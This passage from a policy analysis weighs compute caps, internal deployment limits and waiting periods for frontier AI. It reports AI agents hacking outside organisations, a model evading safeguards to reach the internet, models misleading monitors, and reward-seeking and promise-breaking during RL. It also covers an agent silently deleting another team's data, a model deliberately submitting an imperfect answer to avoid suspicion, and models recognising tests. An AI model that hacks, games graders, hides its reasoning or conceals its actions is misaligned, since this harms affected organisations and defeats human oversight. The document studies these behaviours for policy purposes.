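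Once an open model is published, nobody can recall it or stop users from removing its safeguards. AISI warns that the shrinking lag between closed and open models leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Holding a model back therefore helps most if defenders use the time to make repairs that will still protect them when a comparable open model arrives.

### Use inside the company

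Withholding a model from the public keeps outsiders from misusing it, but the model can still cause harm while staff test it or use it for research. An internal agent may have a network connection, access to the company's code and permission to run programs. An agent that tends to break rules when that helps it score well can do so even if the company never releases it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that within two months Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests. A ban on public release would not have prevented any of these incidents, because they happened during testing. They were rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. But developers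 run so many tests that even a rare failure can happen again.

In September another internal OpenAI model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. The pause reduced the risk inside the company, which postponing a product launch could not have done.

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a middle course of offering the models only through particular business, scientific and mathematical applications.

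An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* in International Business Times UK. Axios's sources said that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how often this happened. If the sources are right, staff can't assume they would notice an internal model misbehaving.

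If a company kept a model internal for a long time, outside researchers would have fewer chances to find its faults, and the public would know less about what the most capable systems can do. The company could meanwhile use the model to build a stronger one. This policy would then reduce misuse by outsiders while the risks inside the company grew.

Some proposed laws would not cover internal use. Just Security wants regulators to be able to test a model and stop its release, but only when the developer wants to make it broadly available. Amodei's proposal would also let regulators block training and internal deployment, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Companies would have to assess a model's alignment, security and monitoring risks before starting either.

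Anthropic has voluntarily taken some steps of this kind. It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur describes these mainly as protection against theft of the parameters or the company's methods. Protecting outsiders from the model also requires limits on what the model can reach from inside the cluster.

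### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

AI companies increasingly use their own models to do AI research. A better model can therefore speed up work on the next one, which may speed up the one after that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a limit on this cycle. He rejects a complete pause in AI development, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

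Anthropic requires its staff to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to work on the capabilities of later ones. They may still use it for alignment, security and other safety work during that time. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait. He wants the law to require all frontier developers to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend that period substantially.

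This access limit applies to the company's own staff and agents. It gives them time to test the new model before it can influence its successor, but research meanwhile continues with the previous model.

Suppose a rule makes a company wait 60 days before using a new model. Its existing model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it 2.2 times as fast. During the wait, the company completes the equivalent of 120 days of unaided research instead of 132. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 12 days' worth in about five and a half days. The wait sets research back further if the new model is a bigger improvement, and the delays add up if the rule applies to many models in a row.

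Two analyses use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI development might unfold. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the delay to superintelligence. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the delay to two earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
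|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The two analyses agree fairly closely, but they rely on the same underlying model, so they are not independent. Lifland also stresses that his figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. He generously assumes, in his estimate for the longer wait, that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid some of the delay by improving its models in smaller steps.

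Even with the generous assumption, the proposal falls well short of what Amodei said he hoped for in September, when he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting periods would not provide that much time. Lifland supports the waiting periods as a first step but wants them to be longer.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his calculations slightly underestimate the effect. Research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can use the results when pretraining begins. The company says the extra time has let it move employees to safety work and fix more than 18,000 security issues, which could be worth more than the delay itself.

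The exemption for safety work may be the hardest part of the waiting period to enforce. The earlier example of a coding model that learns to exploit weak tests shows why. If Anthropic uses its newest model to find and repair those tests, the next model may be less likely to cheat. It may also become a better programmer, because training now rewards code that works. The same project can improve both safety and capability, and under the 14-day rule the company decides how to classify it.

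Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic checks this decision. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work, but he does not say anyone will check the 14 days, record which jobs use the new model or publish those records. He himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic may follow its rule, but the public cannot confirm it.

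Outside evaluators working inside the company could help if they could see those records and challenge the company's labels. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators roughly the same access as employees, but thezvi reports that neither has fully provided it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. The evaluators would also need a standard to apply, and Business Standard notes that no common method exists for deciding when a model can safely help train its successor.

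## Behavioural tests: does misbehaviour shrink with resources?

The theorems on incomplete proxies suggest that a cap could improve a system's behaviour, because a system that pursues a flawed objective less effectively may stop before it does damage. Since 2022, researchers have tested this idea on trained systems by keeping the reward fixed while varying the model's size, training length or number of attempts.

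### Early experiments with a fixed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained neural networks in four simulations: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment for diabetes and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained networks to maximise each one, and scored the networks on what the designers really wanted. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

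In one traffic simulation, the network controls a car that needs to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short journeys, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger ones leave the car parked on the ramp. Suppose there are 20 cars already on the highway, which can drive at 90 km/h if the car waits, but all 21 drive at 80 if it merges. Waiting raises the average speed from 80 to almost 86, even though one car never arrives.

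| Simulation | Flawed rewards tested | Larger networks did worse on the true goal | The change was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin treatment | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These results are some of the best evidence that a cap could improve behaviour without changing the objective. In five of the nine cases, a smaller network with the same reward did better on the true goal. But in four of those five, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, with little warning in the results from smaller networks. A regulator who looked only at the smaller networks would have had no reason to set the cap just below that size.

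Larger networks sometimes did better on both the reward and the true goal. In one version of Riverraid, networks were rewarded for surviving longer and shooting less, while the true goal was the ordinary game score. Larger networks steered more skilfully, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both scores rose, and a cap on network size would have lowered both.

Pan and colleagues also varied how long the networks trained, how precisely they could act and how much they could observe. Longer training in Riverraid first raised the true score and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true score while the reward stayed about the same, and in the COVID simulation more frequent testing of the population had a similar but smaller effect. A compute cap would restrict network size and training time, but it would not restrict better sensors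 or finer controls.

All these networks learned a single task from scratch. A language model starts RL with a wide range of abilities from pretraining, so a regulator can't use the sizes at which behaviour changed in 2022 to predict where it would change today.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran a related test on OpenAI's GPT-3 language models. Developers often train such models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Because these predictions are imperfect, optimising hard enough for high scores eventually produces answers that score well but that people wouldn't like. Collecting enough human judgements to measure this would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They then trained smaller reward models, with between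 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices and used these as the flawed proxies.

The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues found that the true quality of the chosen answer, *R*, follows this curve:

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain in quality rises to 2.1 at *d* = 3, peaks at 2.5 at *d* = 5, then falls to 1.6 at *d* = 8 and zero at *d* = 10. Beyond that point the answers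 are worse than the model's ordinary ones, although the proxy's score keeps rising.

A limit that stopped the process at *d* = 5 would therefore be ideal. But a limit on attempts has only a weak effect on *d*, because *d*² equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which grows very slowly. With the constants above, reaching the peak would take about 200 billion answers to a single question. A worse proxy, with β = 0.25, would put the peak at *d* = 2, or about 150 answers. Even then, halving or doubling the number of answers would change true quality by less than 1%. A regulator wouldn't need to set such a limit precisely, but tightening it somewhat would also achieve very little.

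RL moves a model much further. Quality again rises and then falls, but the curve is slightly different, with log *d* replacing *d* inside the brackets. In the experiments without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Halving the number of steps would therefore roughly halve *d*, and a cap on RL would affect over-optimisation far more than a cap on attempts would.

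Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the smaller model had nearly the same gap between the proxy's score and the true score. The true quality of both models also peaked at almost the same *d*. The size of the reward model mattered much more, with larger ones leading to better answers. A developer short of compute might use a smaller reward model, which in this experiment made the final answers worse.

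*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in quality in methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models in those experiments relied more heavily on simple features such as answer length, so a smaller model may game a reward more crudely without gaming it any less. It is also still hard to predict where quality will peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data.

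### How longer RL changes a model

A language model trained with RL may learn to work out, across tasks, what the grader (the program or model that scores its attempts) will reward, and to do that whether or not its users or developers would want it. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a helpful one behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

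Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences or those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what it believes about both. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy writes code in the style its own grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader.

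They first tried the method on three versions of an open OpenAI model, each of which they had trained to please one party: the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, though less reliably for the version trained to please users. They then applied it to four snapshots from an RL run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

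On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots followed the grader more, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or invented European laws. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little between snapshots. The trend towards the grader was strong on short programming problems and mixed on some longer ones.

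Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. A supervisor asked the model to promise not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

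A cap that ended RL early would have produced a model whose honesty depended much less on its beliefs about the grader, but not clearly a more honest model. The late snapshot kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty. The early snapshot also broke its promise much more often before reading either set of documents than after, perhaps because both sets made honesty more prominent. The danger is that the late model's good behaviour may disappear when it thinks nobody is grading it or when the grader makes a mistake.

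More RL usually makes a model more capable, so the later snapshots might have been better at remembering the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none accounted for the change. But the snapshots all come from one run of one model, and a released model would also have had safety training.

The mix of tasks may matter as much as the amount of training. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to compare reward-seeking with habits that earn a reward in one kind of task. It suggests that RL can favour reward-seeking, even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and colleagues (2026) similarly expect that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

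A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a strategy's weight in the model grows by 10% each time it is rewarded, and there are 100 rewards in total. Reward-seeking starts with a weight of 0.0001 and a task-specific habit with 0.1. If all 100 rewards come from one task, both weights grow by the same factor, and the habit stays 1,000 times as strong as reward-seeking. If the rewards come equally from ten tasks, each with its own habit, each habit is rewarded only ten times and grows to about 0.26. Reward-seeking works in all ten tasks, so it is rewarded all 100 times and grows to about 1.4.

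Both training runs would use the same number of FLOP, so a compute cap would allow both or neither. A capped developer might well choose the more varied training, since it also helps a model learn skills that carry over to new tasks. These are predictions from mathematical models, and the growth of reward-seeking in the o3 run is consistent with them but doesn't prove them.

Misbehaviour also depends on what the tasks reward. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst RL tasks they could find, many of which were broken or impossible. It cheated often and inventively, but it was no worse than the ordinary version on tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot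 and would not try to escape onto the internet. It would do such things only when the researchers told it that it was being graded and made the grader clearly visible.

In other experiments, misbehaviour has spread more widely. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it began to give dangerous advice and praise Hitler. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also examines how training can trigger dishonesty well outside the subject of the training data. Evans's team and Anthropic's both changed a model's behaviour by changing its training data. A regulator who knew only the number of FLOP used to train these models could not have distinguished them from ordinary ones.

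### Longer reasoning and inconsistent mistakes

A model can also do harm without pursuing any wrong goal, simply by acting erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of this kind. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains in the model's average answer, as when it chooses the same wrong option every time. Variance is the error from answers that differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.05 of each. The large model has a quarter of the total error and half the variance, but its incoherence is 50%, compared with 25% for the small model.

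The tests covered science, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, and in all of them models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt when asked about being disconnected. Because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were considerably more incoherent but about equally accurate.

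A direct test of limits on running compute did not favour a cap. When Hägele and colleagues allowed models more reasoning, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger budget gives a model more opportunity to notice and correct its mistakes. Averaging several answers helped more, because averaging ten cuts the variance to a tenth. A strict cap on running compute would make both longer reasoning and averaging harder to use.

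The effect of model size depended on how hard the question was. In the Qwen3 family, tested up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or increased with size, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function. As the models grew, they improved faster at aiming for the right target than at moving towards it steadily.

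Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a bad goal. If so, a larger model with the same training would be less worrying than the theory suggests. But their tasks had clear right answers, so the objective itself was sound. They warn that a wrong objective could become the main source of error as models improve, because the other sources shrink. Their results are therefore least reassuring when a developer trains a more capable model on the same flawed reward.

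### Comparing released models

Companies and outside testers also score the models that customers use. IT之家 reports that the score on Anthropic's misalignment measure, where lower is better, falls with each step up in model size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

The security company Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

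The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
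| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models on the market cheat the least, which is evidence against the idea that more resources lead to more misbehaviour. But the table doesn't show that more resources improve behaviour either. Fable 5.2 is larger than Opus 5.5 but has the same cheating rate. The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the developer may matter more than model size.

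Differences in training could easily account for this. Højmark and colleagues mention that METR caught an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. A few months later, GPT-6.2 Sol was near the top of Gray Swan's table. METR and Gray Swan use different tests, so their rates are not directly comparable. Still, OpenAI probably reduced cheating greatly in the meantime, and it did not do so by making its models less capable.

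The ranking also depends on the kind of misbehaviour, so a low score for cheating doesn't guarantee a low score for other kinds. Fakti.bg reports that hidden instructions planted by an attacker succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, which were among the most resistant models. These attacks succeeded 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

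A more serious problem is that a stronger model may be better at recognising a test. OpenAI writes that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of tests for misalignment. Suppose two models cheat only when they don't suspect a test. The stronger model suspects a test in 90% of runs and cheats in 20% of the rest, so its measured cheating rate is 2%. The weaker model suspects a test in 10% of runs and cheats in 10% of the rest, so its measured rate is 9%. The weaker model's measured rate is more than four times higher, but in real use, where neither model suspects a test, it would cheat half as often as the stronger one.

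Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this may miss some cases. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that it was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned one. They also show a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised that a question about graders and users was a test and gave the answer that favoured the users.

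The tests have weaknesses. In November 2026 Anthropic wrote that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it" (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Even the choice between multiple-choice and open questions can change the result. Cheating also distorts capability tests, because a model that exploits a flaw in a task may appear to have a skill it lacks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

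In an exchange quoted in *GPT-6 Astra*, a critic objected that low rates of cheating are not the same as alignment. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon agreed and expected the measures to fail abruptly at some point, but said Astra was still in some real sense more aligned than Sol.

A fair test of a cap would train several models with the same data, rewards and safety training but different amounts of compute, and observe them in situations they could not distinguish from real use. The comparisons of released models fall well short of this. But they show that a developer can sell a very capable model that seldom cheats in tests, so reducing capability is not the only way to lower the measured rate of cheating.

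### Would a limit on pretraining make behaviour worse?

Kaplan warned that under OpenAI's proposed limit, developers might make up for less pretraining with more RL, and so expose their models to more flawed rewards.

Suppose a developer uses six units of compute for pretraining and four for RL. If a rule limits pretraining to three units, the developer can move the other three to RL, raising it from four units to seven. This might recover much of the lost capability, but the model would get 75% more of the kind of training that can teach it to please a grader. A limit on total compute would stop the developer from moving the saved compute to RL. But if RL added more capability per unit, the developer could still cut pretraining further to make room for it.

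The history of o3 makes the warning plausible. Its advantage over GPT-4o came mostly from RL and longer reasoning, and Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking increased during an RL run for o3. Anthropic's misalignment scores improve with larger pretrained models, which also fits Kaplan's view.

Nobody has tested how limiting pretraining would affect a model's behaviour. OpenAI did the o3 run without such a limit, and the snapshots lacked the safety training that might have reduced the problem. The Hacker Opus experiment suggests that even very bad RL may cause misbehaviour mainly in graded tasks. Developers are already increasing RL rapidly without a limit on pretraining, so a limit might speed up that shift rather than start it. A developer that expected to depend more on RL would also have more reason to fix its flawed tasks.

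Kaplan acknowledges that larger pretrained models are harder to monitor because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. He notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning when asked to. A limit on pretraining could therefore make models more inclined to chase scores but also easier to catch doing it. Kaplan thinks developers can keep monitoring larger models by making the monitoring models more capable too, at least for specific kinds of misbehaviour such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation.

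His warning applies most strongly to a rule that limits only pretraining. It applies less strongly to one that also counts RL, and it doesn't apply to limits on chips or on access to finished models.

### Weak models that cheat often

The best argument for caps is that smaller models can do less damage when they behave badly, even if they behave no better than larger ones. METR's review of Anthropic's safety case supports this.

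In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* says the report considers three threats: misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

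Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave well. They found the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

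The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says the company removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change. The judgement also concerns catastrophes, and a model too weak to cause one can still delete a customer's files.

If METR is right, the limits of current models protect people more than companies' attempts to align them do. Keeping models within those limits would then be a reasonable precaution, even if it didn't make them less inclined to misbehave. It would also protect against misbehaviour that the tests had missed, because a model can't carry out an attack beyond its abilities, however well it hides its intentions.

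Gray Swan's figures illustrate how capability and cheating rates combine. Over 10,000 similar tasks, a model with a cheating rate of 62.8% would cheat 6,280 times, and one with a rate of 0.8% would cheat 80 times. The second model would still do more total harm if its incidents were on average more than 78.5 times as damaging. If people also gave it ten times as many tasks because it was more useful, that threshold would fall to 7.85 times.

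A ratio like that is easy to imagine. A weak agent that fakes a test result may waste an hour of a programmer's time, while a strong agent with access to a company's network could expose every customer's records. The strong agent's cheating may also be harder to notice. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A weaker model might have submitted a perfect solution and been caught.

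If both models do only routine office work, however, few incidents will be serious, and the model that cheats 80 times will be much safer. Replacing it with a weaker, less honest model would make things worse. A weak model can also cause serious damage if people give it a dangerous job. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports Gray Swan's concern that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more important ones. A cap therefore reduces harm most reliably where the damage depends on rare skills, such as breaking into well-defended networks.

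Safety that comes from limited capability may not last long. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research had been low for Anthropic's models as of 15 July. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A cap would preserve this kind of safety only if it tightened as training methods improved. Otherwise, developers would eventually train models within the limit that could cause catastrophic harm, and safety would then depend on the alignment training and monitoring that METR found hard to trust.

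## Forecasts of what a deliberate cap would achieve

No government has capped the compute of a leading AI developer, so estimates of what a cap would achieve come from argument, forecasting models and studies of past research. Interest in these estimates grew in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI research. IFP points out that pacing could mean many different policies, and several groups have since proposed specific ones.

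### A 15% share for capability research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean, writing for the AI Futures Project, propose that from January 2027 AI companies use at most 15% of their compute for research that makes models more capable. Companies would regularly publish how they divide up their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the proposal would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems that do AI research produce better successors at an accelerating pace.

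The company could use the chips freed from capability research to earn money or support safety work, rather than switch them off. In one example, it starts with 64% of its compute in capability research, 19% serving customers and 4% in other research. After cutting capability research to about a fifth, it has 51% for customers and 11% for other research.

To produce these figures, the company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into categories. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that auditors would have to confirm both that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports and that the company has no others. Hidden chips matter a lot under a tight cap, because a company that secretly put another 5% of its compute into capability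 research would use a third more than the rule allows.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* also favours a hard cap on the compute that companies use for internal research. It argues that the better-known alternatives, such as a six-month pause in training, a ban on new data centres or a tax on tokens, all have significant downsides.

### Where a year's delay could come from

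A company whose compute was cut to a tenth would still have the models it had already trained and would keep finding better methods, though more slowly, so its progress would not slow in proportion to the cut.

As a simplified example, suppose a company's capability is a stock of 100 units, training adds 10 units a month, and better methods double that monthly amount every ten months. The stock doubles in about 8 months. With a tenth of the chips, training adds only 1 unit a month at first. If methods improve as fast as before, doubling takes 30 months, about four times as long. If they improve half as fast because the company can run fewer experiments, it takes 43 months, nearly six times as long.

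According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes the intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Simulations with a modified version of the group's model give speedups of roughly 3.5 to 8 times. Much of the uncertainty is about how quickly methods are improving today. The group polled AI researchers to estimate another input to the model, how strongly that improvement depends on compute for experiments.

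Cutting capability research from 64% of a company's compute to 15% is a 4.3-fold reduction. If a tenfold cut slows progress fivefold, this one slows it about 2.8-fold. Progress that would have taken seven months then takes about 19, a delay of about a year, and progress that would have taken 18 months takes about 50, a delay of more than two and a half years. The delay therefore depends heavily on how fast the intelligence explosion would be without a cap, which nobody knows.

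This calculation also assumes that the company's total compute stays the same. The proposed cap limits a share of that total, so the permitted amount grows as the company buys chips. If total compute doubled every year, 15% of the new total would exceed 64% of the old one after little more than two years.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete reliably. A horizon that doubled every five months would then double every ten. This result holds only if progress in methods slows along with compute. The paper reports a test of part of its theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, in which larger training runs produced longer horizons, roughly as predicted. But comparing finished models can't show whether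 researchers with less compute would have discovered fewer methods.

Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. A year would still be nearly three times the delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait before companies use new models for research.

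The extra time might also come too early. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, warns that a cap set at a constant share of compute would gain most of its time while models are still relatively weak. Extra time would be most valuable later, when mistakes could do more damage and stronger models could help with safety research.

If only American companies accepted the cap, Chinese developers might catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take them about a year if American development stopped completely, partly because they would have no newer American models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects that the United States would lose part of its lead under limits on compute, but probably not all of it. Each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses proportionally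 less ground.

### Deciding what counts as capability research

Larsen and Dean define capability research broadly, as any use of compute that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experimenting on algorithms and data, training stronger models, and running AI agents that help with either. They concede that their definition isn't crisp and has many edge cases. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute it has labelled as something else.

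That condition is hard to check and, as with the exemption for safety work in Anthropic's 14-day rule, one project can serve both purposes. A company can also train on what its models produce for customers. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data from outsiders. Otherwise a company could hire another firm to run its model, mark the results and send them back.

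The August proposal avoids having to define safety work. A company would have to spend perhaps 25% of its compute on research whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. It could still use that compute for capability research, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. However, researchers might avoid using the company's best code and newest methods because they would have to reveal them, which could make their safety work less relevant to the most advanced models. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at around 5%, a share small enough that spending all of it on capability research would do little harm.

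Another 70% of the company's compute would go to customers, leaving 5% for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capability research. The effective share for capability research is therefore 10%, double what the rule appears to allow.

### An international limit on training

If one country adopts a cap, others may not follow. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines what governments would need in order to restrain AI development worldwide. Barnett, who works at MIRI, builds on an international agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025.

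Under that agreement, countries would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. They would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, where hardware would check that nobody was using the chips for banned training. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could do much of the work of building a dangerous successor.

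A limit on training works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters to train and any model that developers can train below the limit is safe. Better ways of training across scattered machines would undermine the first condition, and more efficient training methods would undermine both.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP and left clusters of up to eight H100 chips unmonitored. Even at full speed, about 10^15 operations per second each, eight chips would take about four years to reach the limit. But if better methods cut the compute needed to train a given model sixfold each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take only 2.8 × 10^22 in two years. The same eight chips could then train it in about 40 days at full speed, or about 100 days at 40% of that speed.

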